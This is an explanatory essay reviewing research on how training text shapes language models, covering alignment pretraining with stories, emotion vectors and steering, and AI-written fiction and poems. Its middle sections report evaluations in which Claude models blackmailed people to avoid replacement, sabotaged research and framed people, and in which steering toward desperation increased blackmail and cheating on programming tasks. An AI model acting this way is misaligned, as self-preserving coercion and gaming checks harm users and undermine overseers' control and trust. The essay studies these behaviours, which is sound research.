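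Tice and colleagues tested fiction separately, and it mostly failed. They rewrote out-of-copyright books to include kindly AI characters. In one, Huckleberry Finn travels with a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. The rewritten books came to about 880 million tokens. Another set of 28,872 stories featured a virtuous being identified only by a special symbol. Models trained on either set late in pretraining chose misaligned answers much more often than a model trained on the main set of good examples.

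The stories about the virtuous being helped somewhat. When Tice and colleagues told the model trained on them that it *was* this being, it did better than the model trained on ordinary text. But all the models in this test had also trained on filtered text, which improves scores by itself.

One possible reason for the failure is that novels spend most of their words on other people, scenery and plot. Huck's companion may also never face anything like the choice of whether to deceive its developers. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model of this size may be unable to generalise from a friendly character on a raft to a decision about its own successor. They did not compare the main documents with stories about the same dilemmas, so it is unclear whether the novels failed because they were fiction or because of their subject matter.

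### Anthropic's explanation for the blackmail

Anthropic had better results with stories and drew a bolder conclusion from them. In the company's 2025 tests, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96 percent of scenarios that threatened its goals or existence, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says internet posts about ‘Evil AI’ behind Claude’s blackmail threats*. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tried to find out why.

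They considered three explanations for the blackmail. The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have encouraged it by accident, some other part of post-training might have done so, or safety training might have left a gap where the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They favour the third, partly because nearly all of Claude's safety training at the time consisted of ordinary chats, whereas in the blackmail test the model acts by itself and can send emails. Further safety training also reduced the misbehaviour, which would be surprising if such training had caused it.

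On this account, the model treats the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it by doing what it expects an AI in such a story to do. Kutasov and colleagues say it "most likely learned" these expectations from science fiction.

Part of the evidence comes from another scenario, in which an AI has the chance to sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude. This suggests that safety training had attached good behaviour partly to the character called Claude, and that the model relied more on expectations from before that training when it played a different character. But it still misbehaved quite often as Claude, so the name can't be the whole explanation.

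The rest of the evidence comes from training a model on better stories. Kutasov and colleagues had a base model write fiction about a superintelligent AI that follows Claude's constitution, a document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think and behave. They then trained a model on 14 million tokens of these stories, followed by ordinary chats. This model misbehaved significantly less than one trained only on the chats, even though the stories were not about blackmail or situations like those in the tests.

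A larger collection combined stories with invented blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts about the constitution. Training on it lowered the blackmail rate from 65 percent to 19 percent, but that comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the stories. Better evidence came when Kutasov and colleagues added about 12,000 stories (some 30 million tokens) to their earlier documents. Misbehaviour then fell by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, depending on the test.

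These 12,000 stories portray an AI with good mental health. It sets boundaries, deals with self-criticism and stays calm in difficult conversations, and the narration describes its thoughts and feelings. Kutasov and colleagues chose fiction because a narrator can give a character's reasons as well as its actions, but they admit that any stories about a kind and ethical AI might have worked equally well.

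Stories helped Anthropic's models more than they helped those of Tice and colleagues, but the reason is unclear. Anthropic used more capable models and different tests, and its stories centred on the AI's decisions, while Tice and colleagues often made the AI a minor character. Training the same model on both kinds of story would allow a direct comparison.

### Does the remedy reveal the cause?

Good stories about AI might reduce blackmail by a model whatever caused it, just as a plaster cast helps a broken leg heal however it was broken. They would be a natural remedy if the model had learned to blackmail from science fiction, but they might also work if it had learned from thrillers about humans or essays about the dangers of AI.

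Another Anthropic experiment weakens the inference further, because it got excellent results without stories about AI. Kutasov and colleagues wrote conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. In one, an engineer at a power company asks how far to let automated systems respond to cyberattacks without human approval. Claude declines to choose a threshold and suggests first finding out why an earlier automated response cut off 47,000 customers.

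The next table compares this advice with more direct methods. Each figure is Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour on tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing somebody for a crime.

| Further training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| An assistant resists temptations like those in the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with better ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
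| More of the same, with better ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice was as effective as 28 times as much text about the AI's own temptations. This result can't be compared directly with the fall from 65 to 19 percent, which came from different models and tests. But it shows that a developer can nearly eliminate this misbehaviour without replacing any of the science fiction in the model's training data.

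Training on advice about ethics was not enough by itself, because the result also depended on what the advice said. Claude had revised each answer to fit the constitution more closely, and without that final revision the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent, hardly better than with no further training.

A supporter of the science-fiction explanation can reply that the advice also portrays an AI. A model trained to write as a thoughtful adviser may expect the same character to behave well when it is in trouble itself. This is plausible and fits the idea that the model relies on expectations about characters, but it doesn't show where the bad expectations came from.

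The name test has the same limitation. It indicates that the model behaves worse when it is less firmly in the role of Claude, but the behaviour it falls back on could come from many kinds of text. The scenario itself may also contribute, because an email about an affair, placed next to a threat, strongly suggests blackmail in almost any thriller, whether the character in danger is a computer or a person. Kutasov and colleagues can at least rule out copying from reports of the blackmail test, because Anthropic pretrained the models before publishing those reports.

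Anthropic's public statement was broader and more confident. The Indian Express reports that the company said the original source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", which could include newspaper columns, forum posts and safety papers. The filtering experiment by Tice and colleagues gives this broader claim some independent support, which makes it easier to defend, but the claim is not specifically about science fiction.

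A proper test would train several models from scratch on the same ordinary text, with a different part removed for each. One model's text would leave out only fiction about dangerous AI, another's only non-fiction about dangerous AI, and a third's an equal amount of fiction about human blackmailers. If the first model blackmailed people much less often than the other two, science fiction would be a likely cause. Until someone runs such an experiment, science fiction's influence is a reasonable suspicion with little direct evidence.

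Kutasov and colleagues also acknowledge that they worked mainly with Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and that they don't fully understand why their documents teach the constitution better than chats do. Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero on the blackmail tests, but they warn that this doesn't guarantee good behaviour in situations the tests don't cover. Anthropic (2026) later ran new simulations on frontier models from six developers, including its own, and still found misaligned behaviour when it looked for it.

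Fictional training text can also make a model worse, as Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*.

### Values or expectations about a character?

A model might behave better after training on stories because it has learned something about right and wrong, or because it has learned how a certain character behaves. Its behaviour looks the same in either case while it plays that character, but can differ when it plays another. For example, a model that has learned only that Claude is honest, without learning to value honesty itself, may lie when it plays an AI with another name.

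Most of the evidence points to expectations about a character, and the name test does so directly. Kutasov and colleagues also found that models trained on the constitution answered "what does Claude think" and "what do you think" differently, a gap that persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. A model can evidently learn what Claude is supposed to believe without fully answering as Claude.

The good examples in *Alignment Pretraining* had similarly narrow effects. They changed what a model chose in dilemmas about deception and power, but hardly affected its scores on a standard test of five broad personality traits. They also did not reliably protect against emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Tice and colleagues trained four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports,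 and all four became broadly misaligned. After training on the financial advice, the model that had trained on good examples recommended "absolute censorship" in answer to a question about ruling the world.

Some evidence suggests that training text can teach a model more than a role to play. In Anthropic's experiments, training on examples of an assistant resisting temptation worked much better when the assistant also reasoned well about ethics, even though it took the same action. Training on advice about other people's dilemmas also improved how Claude acted in its own dilemmas. Both results are what one would expect if the model had learned to weigh reasons and could apply them in a new situation.

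But that evidence comes from conversations, not stories. Kutasov and colleagues hope that fiction can do the same by narrating a character's thoughts, and their results are compatible with this. They could test it by training one model on the original stories and another on the same stories without the thoughts. Experiments so far show that stories can change how a model predicts an AI character will behave, and that those predictions can guide the model's own actions, but not that stories teach values that hold when the character changes.

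This could matter more as models improve. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who worked on *Teaching Claude Why*, is concerned that misalignment may become far worse when models start to think of themselves as superhuman AIs. Pretraining text tends to portray such machines much more negatively than ordinary assistants, so a model that saw itself as one could take on worse expectations even if its knowledge of right and wrong stayed the same.

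## What do models learn about emotion from text?

Characters' actions in a story depend heavily on their feelings, so a model that has learned to predict those actions may also have learned something about the feelings. Researchers can check this by giving models the tests that psychologists use on people.

### Emotional intelligence tests

In one emotional intelligence test question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and test-takers choose whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The expected answer is relief. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five tests of this general kind to six models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times. The models averaged 81 percent, compared with 56 percent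 for the people in the tests' original studies.

| What the test asks | Guessing | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What somebody feels, or what caused the feeling | 20% | 60% | 78% |
| Which two emotions somebody feels | 20% | 67% | 85% |
| What somebody in an unpleasant situation should do | 25% | 52% | 78% |
| Which two thoughts you would have after a setback at work | 50% | 56% | 86% |
| What you would do about a colleague's or client's emotion | 20% | 45% | 75% |

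In the fourth test, people scored barely better than guessing. Each question offers two helpful thoughts and two unhelpful ones, such as blaming the boss, and test-takers get half a point for each helpful thought they pick. The test asks people what they *would* think, so someone who admits to brooding loses points. But Schlegel and colleagues describe the models' task as choosing the correct answer. Part of the 30-point gap may therefore exist because people don't always think the thoughts they know are helpful.

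The right answers to most of the questions also come from psychological theories, which textbooks explain at length. A model can do well by learning what psychologists think about emotions, which is real knowledge but not quite the same as understanding Alfonso. The models may also have memorised the first three tests, because the complete questions are online. That probably doesn't explain everything, since the models did equally well on the fourth, whose questions are under copyright.

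Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of all five tests, which they gave to 467 people along with the originals. The two sets seem equally difficult on average, with scores of 62 percent on the originals and 63 percent on the new versions, but some tests became much easier or harder. On the third test, scores rose from 69 percent to 93 percent because many of the new questions were too easy. On the second, they fell from 68 percent to 47 percent. ChatGPT-4 could invent believable emotional situations, 88 percent of which raters found were not close copies of any original, but it was much worse at judging how hard people would find them.

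All six models are now old, and the tests are simpler than real life. Each question contains everything needed to answer it, and one of the options is always right. In real life, someone guessing how another person will take a joke has no list of answers to choose from.

### The sentiment neuron

Test scores don't show how a model represents emotion internally. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) provided some early evidence about these internal representations in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews to predict the next byte, roughly the next character. The reviews had no labels marking them as favourable or unfavourable.

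The network had 4,096 units, each holding a number that changed as the network processed a review. One unit, now known as the sentiment neuron, tracked whether the text was positive or negative. Radford and colleagues used this single number to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and were right 92.3 percent of the time. Using all 4,096 numbers raised this only to 92.9 percent.

The unit that helped to recognise opinions also helped to produce them. When the researchers fixed it at +1 while the network generated reviews, the network wrote things like "Best hammock ever!" At −1 it wrote about broken products and wasted money, though it sometimes included a cheerful sentence.

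Tracking tone helps a network predict many of the words in a review, because a disappointed customer's next sentence will probably be disappointed too. But product reviews are an unusually favourable case, because their whole purpose is to give an opinion. An earlier system trained on books did worse at classifying sentences from film reviews, scoring 79.5 percent against 86.9 for the network trained on product reviews. Radford and colleagues suspected that novels had too little in common with reviews. The sentiment neuron is therefore evidence about what a network can learn from product reviews, not from literature. It also measures only whether text is positive or negative, so it cannot distinguish grief from rage.

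### How to find an emotion vector

Sofroniew and colleagues looked for finer distinctions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They started with 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", and 100 situations, such as somebody finding their grandmother's engagement ring in a pawn shop. Claude wrote 12 short stories for each combination, or 1,200 per emotion and 205,200 altogether. They told Claude not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms. It had to convey the feeling through actions, body language, dialogue, thoughts and setting, much as Eliot thought literature should.

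The researchers ran the stories back through the model and recorded its activations from the fiftieth token of each story, by which point the emotion should be clear. They then averaged the activations over all the stories for each emotion. The average for "afraid" contains much that is unrelated to fear, such as patterns for English grammar and storytelling, so they subtracted the average over all 171 emotions to remove what the stories have in common. To get the final emotion vectors, they recorded activations on emotionally neutral dialogues, found the main ways in which those varied, and removed these patterns too.

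Suppose a model had only two activations and there were only three emotions. Suppose also that the second activation rose with the amount of dialogue in a text, and that neutral texts differed only in that activation.

| Emotion | Average activations | After subtracting the mean, (5, 5) | After removing the neutral pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joyful | (10, 7) | (5, 2) | (5, 0) |
| Sad | (4, 3) | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) |
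| Terrified | (1, 5) | (−4, 0) | (−4, 0) |

The joyful stories happened to contain more conversation, and without the last step the "joyful" vector would respond partly to people talking.

Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results measures how active a vector is in a new passage. A passage with activations (2, 9) scores 2 × (−4) + 9 × 0 = −8 on the "terrified" vector, and one with activations (8, 9) scores −32. The first passage is more frightening, and the dialogue makes no difference. Adding some of the vector to the model's activations steers the model towards terror. For example, adding half the vector to (8, 9) gives (6, 9).

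With two numbers, all three vectors lie on one line, so sadness looks like mild terror. A real model has thousands of activations at each layer, so it can represent many more distinctions.

### Emotions that nobody names

To test whether the vectors responded to more than Claude's own stories, Sofroniew and colleagues ran a large collection of other documents through the model. They confirmed that each vector was most active in passages that illustrated its emotion. The vectors also affected the model's predictions in sensible ways. The "sad" vector raised the probability of "grief", "tears" and "lonely", and the "desperate" vector raised the probability of "bankrupt".

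They then wrote twelve messages from imaginary users that implied an emotion without naming it. In one, the user's daughter has just taken her first steps, and in another, the user's dog of fourteen years died that morning. The vector for the intended emotion was generally active just before Claude's reply. The "loving" vector was active for all twelve, which fits an assistant about to say something kind.

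The model could have relied on the wording of some messages, such as the angry user's "I want to scream". A better test keeps the wording fixed and changes a number. A user says they took a certain amount of the painkiller Tylenol for back pain. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less so.

In another version, the user feels great, says all the pain is gone and asks for help getting more. A program that draws sentiment arcs from a word list would give this message the same happy score at any dose. Changing the dose from 1,000 milligrams to 8,000 made no clear difference in the model's early layers. In later layers, which combine the number with the words around it, the "terrified" vector was considerably more active at 8,000.

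This is good evidence that the vectors respond to what a text means. But the user in this example isn't terrified. The vector reflects the danger of the situation, or the alarm that would suit a reply, so anyone who used it to judge the user's mood here would be wrong.

Characters can also feel one emotion and show another, as Elizabeth Bennet does when she laughs. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a pattern that would track a character's real emotion even when the character hid it. They trained a classifier on invented dialogues, and it correctly picked the hidden emotion from 15 possibilities 76 percent of the time, compared with about 7 percent for random guessing. On ordinary documents, however, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content. They concluded that it had probably learned quirks of the dialogues.

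They did find a pattern for what they call deflected emotion, as when a character stays outwardly calm in a situation that would normally cause anger. They also found that when a text refers to a person again, as with the word "her", the vector for that person's emotion reactivates. A model may therefore retrieve what Elizabeth feels whenever it matters to the next few words, without keeping a continuous record of it.

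### Pleasant or unpleasant, calm or excited

Psychologists often describe emotions on two scales. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal from calm to excited. Terror and gloom are both unpleasant, but terror is high in arousal and gloom is low.

Sofroniew and colleagues used principal component analysis to see whether the vectors had a similar arrangement. This method finds the direction along which the 171 vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. It uses no information about valence or arousal. The first direction accounted for about a quarter of the variation and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounted for about a seventh and ran from serene or reflective emotions to angry or playful ones.

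People in a 1977 study had rated 45 of the same emotions for valence and arousal. Positions along the first direction correlated with the valence ratings at 0.81, and positions along the second correlated with the arousal ratings at 0.66. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation that a straight-line relationship accounts for, about 66 percent for valence and 44 percent for arousal.

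Sofroniew and colleagues do not find this very surprising. They expected that much simpler embeddings of the same stories, or even of the emotion words themselves, might show a similar arrangement. They treat the result mainly as a check that the vectors make sense.

### What steering changes

A model could represent emotions in detail without those representations affecting its behaviour. To test whether they do, the researchers wrote 64 activities, some appealing and some awful, and asked Claude to choose between them in pairs. They summarised the choices with Elo scores, which are used to rank chess players based on their results against each other. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583.

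Claude tended to prefer activities whose descriptions activated the "blissful" vector more strongly (a correlation of 0.71) and to avoid those that activated the "hostile" vector (−0.74). To test whether the vectors affected these preferences, the researchers steered the model with them while it processed half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. By the Elo formula used in chess, an activity that Claude had chosen over a rival half the time would now win about 77 percent of the time with "blissful" and 15 percent with "hostile". Across the 35 vectors they tried, the ones that correlated most strongly with preference also shifted it most.

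This shows that the vectors influence the model's choices, but they may not do so by putting it in a good or bad mood. The researchers added each vector only to the words that described an activity. Adding the "blissful" vector to "format data into tables" may work much like describing the task as blissful. Most people would also prefer a task described that way, whatever their mood.

Steering Claude towards "desperate" or away from "calm" also led to more blackmail and more cheating on programming tasks, while steering in the opposite directions led to less. How unpleasant the emotion is doesn't fully explain this, because steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail. Steering towards "desperate" sometimes increased cheating without any visible emotion in the text, so calm prose is not a reliable sign that these patterns are inactive.

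The vectors came from stories about people in ordinary situations, yet they affected what Claude did as an assistant. This supports the idea that a model draws on the same knowledge of characters when it writes about them and when it acts as one. In a summary of the research, Sofroniew and colleagues compare the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance.

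### Why a base model matters

Claude Sonnet 4.5's emotion vectors might come from its extensive post-training, much of which was intended to make it a considerate assistant. If a base model contains the same vectors, training to predict text is enough to produce them.

Sofroniew and colleagues compared how active emotion vectors were in Claude and in its base model. The activity levels in the two models correlated at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally difficult ones. Post-training had made vectors such as "brooding" and "gloomy" more active and vectors such as "playful" and "enthusiastic" less active. But they used the finished model's vectors for both models, which assumes that each vector means the same thing in the base model.

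Hollowell (2026) avoided this assumption in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* by extracting new vectors from the base version of Google's Gemma 2 27B. Hollowell followed the published method as closely as possible and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write another 205,200 stories. The first direction had a correlation of 0.72 with human ratings of valence, and the second had a correlation of 0.67 with ratings of arousal. With only 45 emotions to compare, neither correlation is reliably different from Claude's.

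Even so, Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated, because the result was unstable, much more so than the one for valence. The arousal result appeared only in the later layers and only with the full set of 171 emotions. In random sets of 27 emotions, the median correlation fell to 0.43, and in some earlier layers it was negative.

Hollowell then skipped the model's layers and averaged the fixed embeddings of every token in the stories. This ignores word order and context, but much of the structure remained.

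| | Embeddings only | Later layer of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with human valence ratings | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Correlation with human arousal ratings | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Similarity of "afraid" and "scared" | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Similarity of "joyful" and "happy" | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Much of the map of emotions therefore comes from which words occur in which stories. Frightened characters tremble and happy ones grin, even if the author never names the feeling. The model learned its embeddings from prediction, so the map is still something learned from text, but a tidy map is weak evidence that a model follows what is happening to a character. The Tylenol test is better evidence, because almost all the words stay the same.

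We still don't have that better evidence for base Gemma. When Hollowell tested the twelve messages that imply an emotion, none matched the right vector under the strict scoring rule. Hollowell chose a different rule after seeing this failure and got much better results, but treats them as a clue rather than a finding. The test also measured activations at the end of the user's message, which was less informative than the start of the reply in Claude as well.

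Hollowell's vectors were also less precise than their names suggest. In 47,274 ordinary documents, they generally picked out emotional passages, but for 90 of the 171 emotions, the token that activated the vector most strongly was a number, a punctuation mark, a blank or a word such as "the". A patent for a combustion engine was among the top passages for both "desperate" and "surprised". Sixteen vectors for kinds of fear responded to many of the same passages. Hollowell describes them as behaving like a single detector of racing hearts, so the 171 vectors may not represent 171 separate concepts.

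### How much depends on the stories?

Both studies used stories written by Claude. A model that writes hundreds of thousands of stories on request may rely on clichéd signs of emotion, and the vectors could reflect them. Hollowell's experiment partly addresses this concern because another company's model processed the stories, but any clichés in them would still come from Claude.

Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, varied which model wrote the stories. Two small post-trained models, Apertus 8B and Gemma 4 E4B, each wrote nine stories for every emotion, and each then processed both sets of stories. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, instead used Reddit comments written by people, which annotators had labelled using 27 emotion categories.

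| Study | Model | Text | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Stories by Claude | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Hollowell | Gemma 2 27B (base) | Stories by Claude | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Van der Ben and colleagues | Apertus 8B | Stories by Apertus | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Van der Ben and colleagues | Apertus 8B | Stories by Gemma | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Van der Ben and colleagues | Gemma 4 E4B | Stories by Apertus | 0.79 | 0.21 |
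| Van der Ben and colleagues | Gemma 4 E4B | Stories by Gemma | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Sun and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Reddit comments | 0.89 | 0.54 |

The figures are not strictly comparable. The last five rows show the best result from any layer, so they look better than they would if the layer had been chosen in advance. Sun and colleagues also compared the directions with the model's own ratings of the emotion words rather than people's ratings.

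Valence appears in every row, regardless of who wrote the text, so Claude's writing habits can't explain it. But for both small models, switching from Apertus's stories to Gemma's at least roughly doubled the correlation for arousal. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity and in physical signs of excitement, but they have not checked this.

The method of analysis also matters. Sun and colleagues raised the figure for arousal from 0.54 to 0.87 by combining several directions instead of using one. Arousal may be spread over several directions, but a combination fitted to only 27 emotions can also look better than it is. When they tested the combined directions against people's ratings of 44,728 single words, the correlation was 0.71 for valence and only 0.23 for arousal. Single words are a hard test of arousal, since "running" could describe a gentle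 jog or an escape from a bear.

None of these experiments used published fiction or compared models trained with and without novels. They show that a model can learn a good deal about emotion from text, but not how much of it came from literature and how much from forums, news and product reviews.

### Functional emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for patterns of expression and behaviour that resemble those of a person influenced by an emotion and that depend on internal representations like these vectors. They write that their results leave open whether models "actually feel anything or have subjective experiences."

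The paper also lists several differences from human emotion. A frightened person has a racing heart and a rush of hormones, and a language model has neither. A person also relates to their own fear differently from anyone else's. In Claude, the same vectors represent the emotions of the user, a character in a story and Claude itself. Claude does have separate patterns for the current speaker and the other speaker, but these swap when the speaker changes.

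Human emotions also last, so someone who has just had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. The vectors mostly represent whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words. Sofroniew and colleagues are cautious about how much this difference matters, because a language model can use any earlier part of the text when it needs to and so may not require a lasting emotional state. Their methods could also have missed such a state.

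A map of the emotions cannot be what makes the difference between representing fear and feeling it, because Hollowell's table of embeddings contains a rough one too, and few people would suppose that a table of numbers is afraid of anything. Also, if an active "terrified" vector amounted to terror, Claude would be terrified every time it processed a ghost story, although someone could reply that ghost stories frighten human readers a little too. A concept of fear without the feeling may still count as a kind of understanding.

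## Can models write stories and poems that move readers?

A ghost story can frighten readers even if its author felt calm while writing it. Researchers can therefore study whether a language model moves people by asking readers, without settling whether the model feels anything. So far, readers have often liked generated poems and single pages of prose as much as human ones, but there is much less evidence about whole novels.

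### The AI-Fiction Paradox

Developers have trained models on thousands of novels, yet Elkins, a literary scholar at Kenyon College, finds that the models still struggle to write a compelling one. She calls this the "AI-Fiction Paradox". It is puzzling because what a model trains on usually has a strong effect on what it writes. She suggests three reasons for the difficulty and illustrates the first with *Pride and Prejudice*, which also provides good examples of the other two.

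One reason is what she calls narrative causation. Events in a good plot should surprise readers when they happen and seem inevitable afterwards. Romance readers know that the couple will end up together, but they shouldn't be able to see how. Darcy at first dismisses Elizabeth as "tolerable" and she thinks him arrogant, but by the end they seem made for each other. Lady Catherine accidentally helps bring this about. She visits Elizabeth to make her promise never to marry Darcy, and Elizabeth refuses. When Lady Catherine complains about this to Darcy, it gives him the hope he needs to propose again. Few readers would predict that, but it follows from what all three characters are like.

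Another reason is that later events change what earlier details mean. In *Pride and Prejudice*, the charming officer Wickham tells Elizabeth soon after they meet how badly Darcy has treated him, and she takes this for frankness. After reading a letter from Darcy, she sees how improper it was to say such things to a stranger, and the earlier scene becomes evidence against Wickham. Elkins points out that writers in many other genres repeat or emphasise whatever matters most, while novelists often hide it. A model that has learned the usual signs of importance may therefore give weight to the wrong details.

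Finally, a novelist has to coordinate feeling across words, sentences, scenes and the whole book. When Mr Bennet reads out the letter about Darcy, the words are cheerful, the scene is painful and the book is about to turn towards its happy ending. Elkins thinks models can keep one scene coherent much more easily than they can manage all these levels together.

This convincingly describes what good novels do, but it has not yet been shown to explain why models fall short. Elkins cites a 2024 test in which models checked claims about novels. They were right 59.8 percent of the time when a single sentence contained the evidence and 41.6 percent when they had to reason about the whole book. She acknowledges that the test measured reading rather than writing, and did not measure surprise or inevitability separately. Many published novels would also fail by her standards, so models should be compared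 with ordinary novelists as well as Austen.

### One plot for 236 countries

In *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) studied what a model writes with almost no guidance. In January 2025 they had gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write 50 stories for each of 236 countries, 11,800 in total. The prompt for Norway was "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story", and the others differed only in the nationality.

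The great majority of the stories had the same plot. Somebody lives in a small town or comes home to one, finds that the community is losing touch with its traditions, and fixes this by organising an event. The stories contained hardly any romance, and their most common word was "heart". In the typical American story, a woman leaves a stressful life in the city and saves her home town. In the Norwegian stories, forest spirits often warn a girl that nature is out of balance. In one story for Ghana, the young people are absorbed in their smartphones until the protagonist organises a festival and teaches everyone traditional dances.

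These plots have none of the surprise that Elkins asks for, but the experiment used only one small model and one prompt. Rettberg and Wigers chose a bare prompt to see what the model would do by default, and they say that simple prompts are not the best way to get good stories. Naming a nationality also makes a story about heritage more likely, and a human writer given the same one-line commission might well write about fjords and festivals too. Rettberg and Wigers add that Hallmark films were already very uniform before anyone used AI to write them.

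### Heroes who have it too easy

Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?*, compared GPT-4's plots with human ones. They collected 819 Wikipedia synopses of recent films, leaving out well-known ones that GPT-4 might have memorised. They then gave GPT-4 each film's genre and a reworded version of its title and opening situation, and asked it to write a synopsis. Sixteen people with a background in English or story analysis labelled 440 of the synopses, with three people reading each one. These readers judged how the main character's fortunes rose and fell, which avoids the problems of scoring single words.

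| Main character's fortunes | Human synopses | GPT-4 synopses |
|---|---|---|
| Steady fall | 14.6% | 1.3% |
| Fall, rise, fall | 9.3% | 1.7% |
| Steady rise | 4.4% | 13.0% |

More than half of GPT-4's plots had the "man in a hole" shape, in which the hero gets into trouble and then out of it. It was also the most common shape among the human plots, but GPT-4 used it more often. GPT-4 also placed the major setback and the climax too early and dealt with them quickly. One reader complained that the writers were "unwilling to put characters in real risk".

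Tian and colleagues also found that GPT-4's plots were less emotionally intense, especially in the second half. That result is less reliable, because GPT-4 chose the adjectives that described the hero's emotions, which were then scored using a word list. A review of *Death of an Author*, a 2023 novella that Stephen Marche wrote with AI, similarly found an "eerie placidity" even in its alarming scenes. Elkins, who quotes the review, thinks this placidity is an accidental safeguard, because a system that could reliably move readers could also manipulate them.

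Better instructions helped a great deal. Tian and colleagues had GPT-4 write stories in three ways. In the simplest, it wrote an outline and expanded it. In the second, it also had to mark the point of no return, the major setback and the climax in its outline. In the third, it used a setback and climax written by people. Readers ranked the three versions, and the table shows how often each came first.

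| Version | Suspense | Emotional effect | Overall preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline only | 7.9% | 14.6% | 13.5% |
| With the model's own turning points | 48.3% | 39.3% | 43.8% |
| With human turning points | 46.1% | 48.3% | 44.9% |

Tian and colleagues describe the result for suspense as an improvement of over 40 percent. This figure is the gap between 48.3 and 7.9. It means readers ranked the improved version first much more often, not that they found it 40 percent more suspenseful.

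In a second experiment, they told GPT-4 what shape to give each story. Readers judged these stories more diverse in 68 percent of comparisons and the outline-only stories more diverse in 23 percent. The percentages reported for this experiment are all multiples of 1/22, which suggests there were only 22 comparisons.

The model's own turning points worked almost as well as human ones, so GPT-4 could write more suspenseful stories than it normally did. But when Tian and colleagues asked it for a particular story shape, it produced that shape only 54 percent of the time on average, and only a third of the time when they asked for a steady fall.

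### Readers who preferred the imitations

The psychologist Brian Porter and the philosopher Edouard Machery got a much more favourable result for AI with poems in 2024. They took five short poems by each of ten poets, including Shakespeare, Emily Dickinson, T. S. Eliot and Sylvia Plath, and had ChatGPT-3.5 write poems in the style of each, using the first five it produced regardless of quality.

According to Nature Asia's press release *人工知能:AIが生成した詩は人間が書いた詩よりも好まれる*, 1,634 people in the first experiment each read five poems by one poet and five AI imitations, and guessed which were which. They did slightly worse than chance. The five poems they least often judged to be human-written were all by real poets.

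In the second experiment, Porter and Machery asked 696 other people to rate ten poems, half of them generated by AI, for 14 qualities such as beauty and rhythm. They told one group that humans had written the poems, told another that AI had, and told the third nothing about authorship. The group that expected AI gave lower ratings than the group that expected human poets for 13 of the qualities, regardless of the actual author. The third group, 230 people, preferred the AI-generated poems.

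Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, reanalysed the third group's answers. For each extra point readers gave a poem, they were 11.5 percentage points more likely to judge it human, whether a person or a model had written it. Readers may have reasoned that a poem they enjoyed must have had a human author, or they may have enjoyed a poem more because they suspected that a person wrote it. In either case, guesses about authorship partly reflect what people like.

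The computer scientist Ernest Davis thought the generated poems were terrible. In *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024), he reports that they contain almost no original thought, metaphor or phrase. One praises art because it "helps us to cope and to cope". Another is the opening of Chaucer's *Canterbury Tales* with a few lines missing, and a third begins with a whole stanza by Dickinson.

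The imitations were also easy to spot with a simple rule. Davis called a poem generated if it was a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet or a set of four-line stanzas rhyming AABB or ABAB, and was right about 88 percent of the time. Most participants knew little about poetry, and 90 percent read it a few times a year at most. But inexperience can't fully explain their mistakes, because Porter and Machery found that the more experienced participants did no better.

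Porter and Machery suggest that people preferred the generated poems because those poems were easier to understand. Davis agrees, and adds that preferring a cheerful, shallow poem can be reasonable. He suspects that more accessible poets, such as Rudyard Kipling or Dorothy Parker, would have done better against ChatGPT. The experiment is good evidence that a simple poem can please casual readers more than a difficult one. It is weak evidence of which poems they would want to read again, and the preference result comes from only ten poems.

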